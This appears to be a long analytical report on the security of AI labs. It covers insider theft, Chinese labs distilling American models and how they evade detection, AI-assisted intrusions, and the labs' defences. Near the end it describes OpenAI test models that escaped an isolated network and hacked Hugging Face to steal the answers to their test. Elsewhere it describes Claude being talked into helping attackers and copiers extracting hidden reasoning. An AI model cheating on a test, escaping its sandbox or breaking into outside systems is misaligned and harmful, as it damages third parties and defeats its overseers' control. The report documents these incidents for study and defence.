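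Background checks at hiring would have done little. Ding had worked for two American chip-design firms, and Google hired him three years before he took anything. Alfozan had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked at Meta. Repeating the checks would help more, because people's circumstances change, but they might still have missed Abouammo's bribes, which went into an account in a relative's name.

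Google told staff to report remote work from abroad and automatically limited network access from China. Ding still uploaded files from Google's network while he was there. A stricter lab could forbid staff to take work laptops to certain countries, which is easy to enforce but awkward for people with family there. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, told Axios that such theft is hard to catch without constant camera surveillance of employees or checks whenever they leave the building.

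These measures are expensive and make it harder for a lab to recruit. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open research culture partly because it attracts staff. Many of the best candidates also come from the countries that most worry security officials. MacroPolo, a US think tank, estimated that in 2022, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. A lab that turned these researchers away would lose much of that talent to competitors, including those in China.

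Suspecting people because of their nationality is unfair to the great majority who have done nothing wrong, and it has a poor record. The first Trump administration's China Initiative brought a series of cases against academics of Chinese origin, most of which failed, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022. Chhabria said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have charged Ding if the case had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, but he let the charges go to trial. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. A rule against Saudi nationals would also have missed Abouammo, who was born in Egypt and lived in the United States.

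Labs can avoid some of this burden by applying the same rules to everyone with access to a given secret. Bulk copying, an undeclared second job and a badge that is in one country while its owner is in another are better warning signs than nationality. Even under equal rules, a ban on taking laptops to China falls mostly on people with relatives there.

### China's limits on its own researchers

China restricts its AI researchers' travel more directly. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that the authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that they might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain them as bargaining chips. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities when they returned.

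Companies have imposed limits too. *The Information*, again citing unnamed sources, reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. A year later the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had barred the two co-founders of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving China while officials reviewed its sale to Meta. That restriction seems to have been meant to keep the company and its technology in Chinese hands rather than to catch spies.

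Taking away a researcher's passport makes it harder for a foreign competitor to hire them or a foreign agency to meet them, but it doesn't stop them from sending a file. It also gives ambitious engineers a reason to leave before they become important enough for anyone to stop them.

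## Copying a model by questioning it

A company that can't hire a competitor's engineers or break into its network can still buy access to its model and train another model on the answers. This is called distillation. Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. American labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. The dispute is about companies that distil another company's model against the owner's terms.

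### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. Someone who owns the teacher can see all the probabilities and train the student to match them. For each position in a text, the training software compares the teacher's probability T(w) for every possible next token w with the student's probability S(w), and calculates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

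KL(T‖S) = Σ T(w) × ln(T(w) / S(w))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical, and it grows as the student gives less probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Suppose the next word could be "cat", "dog" or "fox". The teacher gives them 70, 20 and 10 percent, and the student gives them 50, 30 and 20 percent. The divergence is then about 0.085. The software adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce that number and repeats this over millions of positions.

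Customers of a closed model usually see only the text the model writes. The copier can then only train the student to give a high probability to each token w that the teacher picked, using the loss −ln S(w). If the teacher wrote "dog", training pushes the student towards "dog", even though the teacher gave "cat" 3.5 times the probability. Averaged over many samples, this loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the teacher, so with unlimited samples the student would learn the same thing as it would from the full probabilities. But the copier has to pay for every sample, and each one gives much less information than the full set of probabilities.

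A copier writes questions about the skill it wants and collects the teacher's answers. It filters out the bad ones, for example by running the code or checking the sums, and trains its own model on the rest. It can also ask the teacher to grade its model's attempts, using the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, or to write thousands of practice tasks.

### What copies well

Reasoning skill copies well into a model that already knows the subject. In a January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek reported training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on R1's answers. That model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's answers, solved 47 percent.

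Very few examples can be enough to improve a model. In the s1 project, also from early 2025, a Stanford-led team trained a Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. The Qwen model's score on the same competition rose from 27 to 50 percent. A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so most of what it needed must already have been in its weights.

The size of the student limits what it can learn. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved only 29 percent of the AIME problems. Broad knowledge is also harder to copy than a method, because a student learns few facts that are missing from the collected answers. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 62 percent and R1 scored 72.

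Training works better when the teacher model evaluates the student model's own answers. Alibaba reported in 2025 that a small Qwen3 model trained on its teacher's answers solved 55.0 percent of the AIME problems. When the student wrote the answers itself and Alibaba trained it to match the teacher's probabilities for them, it solved 74.4 percent, using about a tenth of the computation that reinforcement learning required. Alibaba could do this because it owned both models. Later that year, Microsoft researchers did something similar without the teacher's probabilities. They trained a third model to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's and used its scores to train the student. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it.

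A copy may also lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic warns in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep protections against uses such as weapons development. This is plausible, because a copier collects useful answers and has little reason to collect refusals. But the copier can add its own restrictions. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

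### Anthropic's three campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through proxy services that resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

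| Lab | Exchanges (more than) | Tokens, at 2,000 an exchange | Skills sought | What pointed to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | Reasoning, grading, censorship-safe answers | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request data that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | Reasoning with tools, coding, computer use, vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
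| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

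No outsider can check these attributions, because Anthropic published its conclusions but not the underlying records. Even those records would show only who sent the requests, not what the lab did with the answers. Some of the traffic may have been ordinary work. American security agencies later wrote that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. Fixing bugs and collecting training data can both involve many coding requests. Anthropic says it recognized the campaigns by their repetition, with variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

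The three campaigns collected far less data than is used to pretrain a model. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, their 16 million exchanges come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pretrain its V3 model. Even if the average exchange were ten times longer, which is possible when a model works through a long coding task, the total would be only about 2 percent.

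Pretraining gives a model its general knowledge and takes far more text than the campaigns' exchanges contain. Post-training, which refines how a model performs particular tasks, needs much less data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models, and the three campaigns produced 20 times as many exchanges. MiniMax's exchanges alone could have shaped every skill it was targeting. The effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges is harder to judge, because they are 150 times as many as the examples s1 used but less than a fifth of the number DeepSeek used to distil R1.

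The text was also cheap. At $15 per million tokens, the 2025 list price for output from Anthropic's mid-range models, 32 billion tokens would cost $480,000, and DeepSeek's share would cost $4,500. A copier saves mostly on the research and computing that went into the original model.

### OpenAI, Google and Alibaba

OpenAI and Google made similar reports in February 2026. OpenAI told a congressional committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google described one attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini, which Lawfare compared with the 16 million Anthropic reported. OpenAI later said it had also disrupted an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot.

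In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had run the largest campaign of this kind it had measured. According to Euronext (2026), the letter put the campaign at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 58 billion tokens.

The exchanges average only about 26 per account per day, which a busy office worker could easily send. A lab that checks accounts one at a time would see nothing odd, so it has to work out which accounts belong together. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the letter.

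### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They wrote that distillation was the "critical core" of these companies' development.

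The advisory lists the American models that each company allegedly copied. Moonshot allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and Z.AI allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. According to the agencies, the companies avoid detection by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, sending requests through middlemen that strip out identifying data, and switching automatically to another route when a lab blocks one. To get at hidden reasoning, they ask a model to imagine and write out the thinking behind an answer it has already given.

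Some of this repeats what Anthropic had already published, including the prompt about imagined reasoning and MiniMax's 24-hour switch, so the two accounts are not fully independent. The agencies presumably have their own intelligence, but the advisory doesn't separate it from what the companies told them.

The dates in the section on DeepSeek are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, which came out in December 2024 and January 2025. But the list includes Claude 3.7, which came out in February 2025, and GPT-5, which came out that August. The agencies may have meant the updates to V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later in 2025, but the list also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September, well after mid-2025. The accusation may still be true, but these errors are a reason to be careful with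 its details.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because, they said, it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. The figure covers only the final training run, but the agencies did not estimate what the data was worth, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they offered no independent accounting.

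The agencies' only statement on Beijing's role was that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) stresses that this is a hedged claim about awareness, not direction. SecureWorld adds that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction.

### The replies from China

China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called the accusation baseless and distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It accused Washington of double standards because American companies "extensively distill Chinese models", and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.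 It also called American labs' geographical restrictions unfair terms.

The charge of double standards is weaker than it sounds, because Chinese labs release their models openly. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems, but DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation, so an American company that distils R1 has DeepSeek's permission. The same applies to one item on the agencies' list, because Moonshot's alleged sources include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence.

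China's Foreign Ministry said the country's progress came from technological self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that the ministry did not address any of the allegations against particular companies and that the companies had not publicly rebutted them. *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), an Associated Press story, says DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

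Moonshot has answered on one point, telling Chinese media that the improvements in Kimi K3 came from changes to the model's architecture and not from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot could have improved the architecture and also used Claude's answers in post-training, so its explanation and the agencies' accusation could both be partly true.

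Chinese researchers have been more open than the companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for a November 2026 story, which NDTV carried as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers wrote in April 2025 that they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate teams of AI agents.

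These papers are the best public evidence that distillation of American models is common in China, because the researchers who did it wrote them. They are weaker evidence for the campaigns that Anthropic and the agencies describe, because collecting a few thousand answers for an academic paper is very different from sending millions of requests through false accounts.

### Detecting patterns of use

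Labs' first defence is to look for accounts that behave like a data-collection system. Anthropic uses software that recognises typical distillation prompts, including attempts to draw out the model's reasoning, and links accounts that act together. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' warning signs, such as use with no idle periods, new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately, and sudden changes in identifying data.

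An honest business that runs AI agents overnight, or a researcher who puts thousands of test questions to a model, looks much like someone trying to copy it. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest detection system had a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. Zhou (2026) summarises the report in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* but doesn't specify whether the rate applies to accounts or requests. If it applies to accounts, a lab with a million honest customers would wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them. If it applies to requests, a developer who sends 100 a day could trigger a false alarm about every ten days.

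A false alarm can harm a legitimate customer. Anthropic gradually cuts the quotas of suspected distillers, bans accounts, and charges for some malicious requests even when they return nothing usable. The company said its October measures had reduced the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent and had led it to ban tens of thousands of accounts. It also acknowledged lost revenue, heavy engineering costs and possible disruption to legitimate users. Those results are self-reported and cover only the extraction Anthropic can detect.

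### Hiding the reasoning

A model's step-by-step reasoning is more useful to a copier than its final answers, because a new model can learn a method from it. OpenAI and Anthropic hide the full version, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation also led Google to stop showing Gemini's reasoning to users. Labs often give customers a summary instead, which shows roughly how the model reached its answer but makes poorer training data.

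Hiding the reasoning makes the product worse for honest users. A programmer who can't see the full reasoning has more trouble finding where the model went wrong. Academics also lose a source of data; the s1 project, for example, depended on reasoning that Gemini still showed at the time.

Copiers have also found ways around it. They can have a model write out the "imagined" reasoning behind a finished answer. This may not match what the model actually did, but a plausible worked solution can still be useful for training. Anthropic made changes in October in response to this kind of extraction. Developers normally send the whole conversation back with each request, so a copier could insert false earlier turns that lead the model to reveal more. Anthropic now restricts such edits and stops its older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. The restriction on edits also limits developers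 who edit conversations for ordinary reasons, such as cutting old material to save money.

### Altering the answers

The agencies also recommend giving suspected copiers worse training data. A lab can provide shallower reasoning, vary the steps that lead to the same correct answer, make the style inconsistent, or pass the requests to a weaker model. The agencies advise against telling suspects, who would then switch to another account.

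This secrecy is hard on customers the lab wrongly suspects. A banned customer knows about the ban and can appeal, but one who gets slightly worse answers may never find out. The Next Web objects that companies would be degrading service for people they have proved nothing against. The agencies want labs to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of any changes, but SecureWorld notes that it is difficult to distinguish a distiller from a large customer or a benchmarking project. Now that the recommendation is public, any heavy user who gets a poor answer may wonder whether it was deliberate.

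The method may not work for long against the most capable copiers. The advisory describes Chinese companies running quality checks to detect such countermeasures, and a copier who tests the answers before training can discard the bad ones. But the checks cost money, and changes to the reasoning are harder to spot than wrong answers.

### Sharing signals between labs

A proxy network can spread its requests over several labs and cloud companies, so each one sees only part of the campaign. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities, and the agencies want the whole industry to do so. If only one lab tightens its defences, copiers can move to another, so Anthropic has urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

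Competitors that agree on which customers to refuse risk breaking antitrust law. In its June letter, Anthropic asked Congress to clarify the rules so that labs can exchange information about distillation, according to RANE (2026). SecureWorld adds that there is no established system for this sharing, and that the agencies did not specify who should run one. Sharing would also put honest users at risk, because companies could exchange details of their accounts, and one lab's mistake could get them banned by several.

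### Theft, breach of contract or competition

American officials often describe distillation as theft. An April 2026 memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation campaigns. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) went further and described them as "cracking into" American networks. Anthropic and the three agencies describe customers who lied about who they were and used a paid service in ways its terms forbid, and none of them says the companies broke into a lab's network.

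Breach of contract is therefore the most straightforward claim. But it is hard to enforce, because a lab would have to prove who was behind thousands of fake accounts and then collect damages from a company in China. The US government also has no obvious role, since terms of service are private agreements.

Intellectual property law is harder to apply. American copyright protects only work by human authors, so a lab would struggle to claim copyright in its model's answers. Trade secret law allows people to reverse-engineer a product they have lawfully obtained, but it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, and a lab could argue that using false accounts is misrepresentation. Its case would be stronger for reasoning it keeps hidden than for answers it sends to every customer. Economic espionage, the charge that failed against Ding, would be even harder to prove, because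 evidence that Beijing was aware of the campaigns wouldn't prove that the companies intended or knew that the campaigns would benefit the Chinese state.

Distillation is not illegal, according to Reuters. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US officials warned that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials defended the technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no firm commitments, according to an American official. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

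The labs' own history weakens their moral case, because they trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. Fortune (2026) contrasted Anthropic's complaint with the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle copyright claims over books. A novelist might see little difference between a lab that learns from novels and a company that learns from the lab's model. One difference is that the distillers allegedly used false identities to get past a restriction the owner was actively enforcing. But part of Anthropic's settlement concerned pirated copies, so it too had obtained material in ways the owners had not allowed.

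Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to put offenders under sanctions or on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Zhou found that the government had done neither over distillation by mid-October. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, argues for a House bill that would penalise the practice, because a longer lead would give American labs more time to make their models safe. Congress had not passed it by mid-November. Until Congress acts or a court rules on one of these campaigns, "theft" expresses the accusers' view.

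### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and each side had an interest in its answer, because American officials want support for tougher measures and people close to the Chinese companies want credit for their work.

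IFP roughly estimates that distillation cuts a potential 13-month lead by about half, an estimate that falls between the two. If so, distillation is very important, but Chinese labs would still be only about a year behind the frontier without it, which would mean they can do more than copy.

The experiments suggest that distillation can quickly improve reasoning, coding and tool use in a model that is already good, but can't replace pretraining. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that depending on distillation could stifle original research.

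Anthropic, which favours strict controls on chip exports, argues that distillation strengthens the case for them because large-scale extraction needs advanced chips. That argument is only partly convincing, because the American lab's chips produce the answers and the copier then trains on a tiny amount of text compared with pretraining. Reinforcement learning on tasks that the teacher wrote or graded does need many chips. But a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation attracts developers short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query. If so, distillation lets Chinese labs make up for part of their shortage, while chip controls still restrict the pretraining of new flagship models.

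Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, similarly told VOA that measures against distillation would affect some Chinese labs sooner than limits on computing power, because they interfere with the post-training of intermediate releases. He said limits on computing power would have a major impact on large pretraining runs. If Anthropic's October defences work as well as it says and other labs follow, updates to Chinese models should soon slow down. The size of the slowdown would be better evidence of how much those models depend on distillation than anything available now.

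The test has already become harder to interpret, because on 19 November a US rule began to restrict Chinese companies' access to overseas data centres with advanced chips. A week later Reuters reported that Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule, and one source said the new restrictions could delay it into 2027. A slowdown this winter could come from having fewer answers from American models, fewer American chips, or both.

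## AI models as tools for breaking into labs and defending them

Attackers can use AI models to find weaknesses in a lab's network, and the lab can use them to find those weaknesses first. Both sides now rely on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. An agent can search code for flaws and combine several small ones into a working break-in.

### Searching gets cheaper for both sides

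Companies used to get some protection from how tedious their systems were to search. Few attackers would read millions of lines of code to find one mistake, or check thousands of old accounts for one that still gave access to something important. An AI agent will do both, so the size and complexity of OpenAI's shared code repository no longer protect it much. The security start-up Hacktron AI calls the old advantage "security through complexity" and thinks AI is removing it.

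Attackers also need fewer people. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group in China, probably state-sponsored, had used Claude to attack roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks*, the group convinced Claude that it worked for a security firm running defensive tests, and Claude then did most of the work with little human help. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic is the only source for the details, and it was describing misuse of its own product.

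Defenders can give an agent their source code and system documents, which outsiders usually lack. They can also get the best models first, because American labs have offered their strongest hacking models only to vetted users, and comparable open-weight models arrive some months later. In *The Defender's Window*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, urges companies to use those months to fix their systems. An open letter from AI labs and other companies in August 2026 made a similar case, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that its signatories expected attacks to become more numerous and more complicated in the months ahead. OpenAI sells security tools, so it has a commercial reason to urge speed, but the abilities of rivals' models and open-weight models also support its warning.

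The second advantage depends on the labs keeping their weights safe. A state that stole a new hacking model as soon as training ended would have it before most defenders did.

Three intrusions in 2026 give some idea of what such models can do against AI companies, though no rival lab planned any of them. Security firms carried out two under programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws, and the third was a test at OpenAI that went wrong.

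### Hacktron and OpenAI

In late July three Hacktron researchers in India got into the ChatGPT accounts of people who used OpenAI's community forum, including some OpenAI employees, and could read their conversations. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that some employees had linked their accounts to other services, including internal email, so the researchers could have gone further. They also reached OpenAI's internal code repository and showed that they could propose changes to it. They avoided looking at or downloading sensitive code, according to Newsit's *Ερευνητές «χάκαραν» την OpenAI με τη βοήθεια του Claude*.

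The ability to propose changes matters as much as the ability to read the code, because a spy who got a hostile edit past the reviewers could gain lasting access. OpenAI has since fixed the flaws, and it says the repository contains no model weights.

The researchers first tried Claude Opus 4.8, which found a flaw but couldn't turn it into a working attack. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that night, and the researchers used it to get in the next day. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, told CBS News that the job took the team less than three days and would have taken him two to three months alone. Three people working for three days is nine days of labour, so by his estimate the model made them about seven to ten times as productive. The gain would be larger if, as Hacktron reported, the work took only a few hours of human time.

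The whole project also uncovered flaws in Slack, Zoom and Meta's systems. It lasted two months and used less than $3,000 worth of AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*, and OpenAI paid a $6,500 reward. Hacktron's resources put it between RAND's second and third classes of attacker. Its AI bill fits easily within the $10,000 that RAND allows a lone professional (OC2), but two months' wages for three researchers would not. By RAND's 2024 scores, a team of ten (OC3) could probably exploit an unknown flaw at an ordinary company, but a lone professional could not.

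Hacktron's case is better evidence that AI speeds up experts than that it replaces them. Pedhapati is a veteran, and the team had already hacked Apple, Google and Microsoft Teams. The researchers also had a version of Claude that Anthropic offers to qualified security professionals, and Claude might have refused an ordinary customer more often. Anthropic supplied the tool, but Hacktron chose the target, hoping that reporting the flaws would earn it access to one of OpenAI's less restricted hacking models.

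### Cathedral Systems and Anthropic

Cathedral Systems, a start-up that sells AI-based hacking and defence to the US government, reported its break-in to Anthropic in early October, and *The Washington Post* published the story on 26 October. Cathedral said its agents had taken less than 12 hours to reach meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. The agents got in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies.

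Anthropic described a narrower breach, saying Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports the company as saying that nobody had reached its source code or weights. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had cut off access the same day, and that it had no sign of anyone else using the same flaws. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum.

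Both companies have a financial interest in how this looks. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Cathedral had raised $160 million, and Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) remarks that a frightening report is its best advertising. The most useful opinion comes from Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the findings at the newspaper's request. He thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have handled its outside software much better.

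Human researchers at Cathedral spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success before Cathedral's AI agents got in through Anthropic's suppliers. Because both the attacker and the target changed, nobody can tell how much of the speed of the 12-hour break-in came from the agents and how much from choosing an easier way in.

Infobae describes each lab as two companies. One builds models behind strong defences, and the other pays salaries, sells licences and chats on Slack, using the same tools as ordinary businesses. The description fits these cases, since the intruders got in through the business side. But neither security firm is known to have tried to take the weights, so these cases don't show how well the stronger defences work. The distinction also matters less for algorithmic insights, because staff discuss their methods in meetings and chats that the office software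 records.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The third intrusion began inside OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced the safeguards that normally stop them from doing so. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. They ran in an isolated environment with no direct internet access.

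The models found a previously unknown flaw in software that connected the environment to the outside, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. OpenAI (2026) says they then inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. They broke into its live systems and took solutions from its main database. They also found login details exposed online and used them to access four accounts on four other services.

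Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. It detected and stopped the intrusion itself, before it knew whose models were responsible.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and OpenAI staff traced the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner.

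The attack on Hugging Face was an accident, since nobody at OpenAI intended it and the models were trying to cheat on a test. It is still alarming for a lab's own security, because a thief who wanted the weights would also have to get from an isolated part of the network to a machine with internet access, and OpenAI's models found such a route without human guidance. OpenAI's July account doesn't list weights among the things the models reached.

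In response, OpenAI paused AI training for two weeks while other research continued, and said its new controls would increase the computing needed for parts of training by an average of 20 percent. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the investigation had probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing.

Safeguards on commercial models also hindered the defenders. Hugging Face tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial models, which blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on its own machines, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. Two months later, American agencies accused Z.AI of distilling OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

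### The labs search their own systems

OpenAI has since used its models to look for flaws in its own systems. It declared a "code red" and mobilised more than 250 people to find and fix flaws in over 100 areas of its services, ahead of everything except critical business operations. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. OpenAI then began turning the effort into a permanent "Defense Factory", in which agents search for flaws, try to reproduce them in a copy of the real system, find the team responsible, write a repair and test it. People still review the important changes.

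OpenAI published some of the results:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Findings that duplicated others | 37% |
| Findings that agents reproduced in a running system | 19.5% |
| False alarms left after that test | 0.81% |
| Proposed owners that teams accepted | 90.6% |
| Repairs that OpenAI had to undo | 0.53% |

If the first two figures describe the same pool, 1,000 raw findings would include about 370 duplicates and 195 flaws that an agent could demonstrate. The rest may also include real flaws, since some tests failed only because the agent couldn't set up the system properly. The low rate of false alarms matters because engineers stop reading reports that are usually wrong.

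OpenAI also found that some repairs engineers had approved had not yet reached all its machines. Such a flaw appears fixed in the records, but an attacker can still exploit it. The agents now check the running systems as well.

In November, after Reuters asked about employees' complaints, OpenAI said it was planning its "next internal security sprint". The Indian Express reported that Thibault Sottiaux, the executive in charge of product development, had recently taken over securing OpenAI's internal systems.

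Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, as quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*. That total can't be compared with OpenAI's 53, which covers a single day and only urgent or high-priority issues. Amodei called Anthropic's number typical of what AI is finding across the industry, and the software blogger who writes Birchtree had heard of higher ones.

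### How many flaws remain

A count of repairs doesn't show how secure a system is, because it leaves out the flaws that remain. A lab that has fixed 18,000 flaws could have 100 left or 82,000. In this passage, Amodei also doesn't say how many of the issues were serious.

Two independent searches of the same system would give a rough estimate of the total. Suppose the first finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m flaws turn up in both. The first search found the share m/n₂ of the second search's flaws, so it probably found about the same share of all the flaws there are. The total N is then roughly

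N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If one model finds 1,000 flaws, another finds 800, and 600 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 1,333. The two searches have found 1,200, which leaves about 130 still to find. If only 100 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 8,000, and about 6,300 remain even though the lab has repaired more flaws than in the first case.

This estimate is usually too low, because flaws that are easy to find tend to appear on both lists and make the searches look more thorough than they were. It also leaves out flaws that neither model can find. OpenAI's 37 percent duplicate rate can't be used as m, because OpenAI pooled agents' findings with older reports and one source may have reported the same flaw several times. Neither lab has published the data an outsider would need for the calculation.

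Each new model may be able to exploit flaws that earlier ones couldn't. Hacktron failed to exploit one flaw one day and succeeded the next, so a problem that a lab classes as minor may become urgent when a better model comes out. Engineers also introduce new flaws as they write and change code. A lab therefore has to repeat the search with each new model, and a fall in the number of serious new findings would be more reassuring than a large number of repairs.

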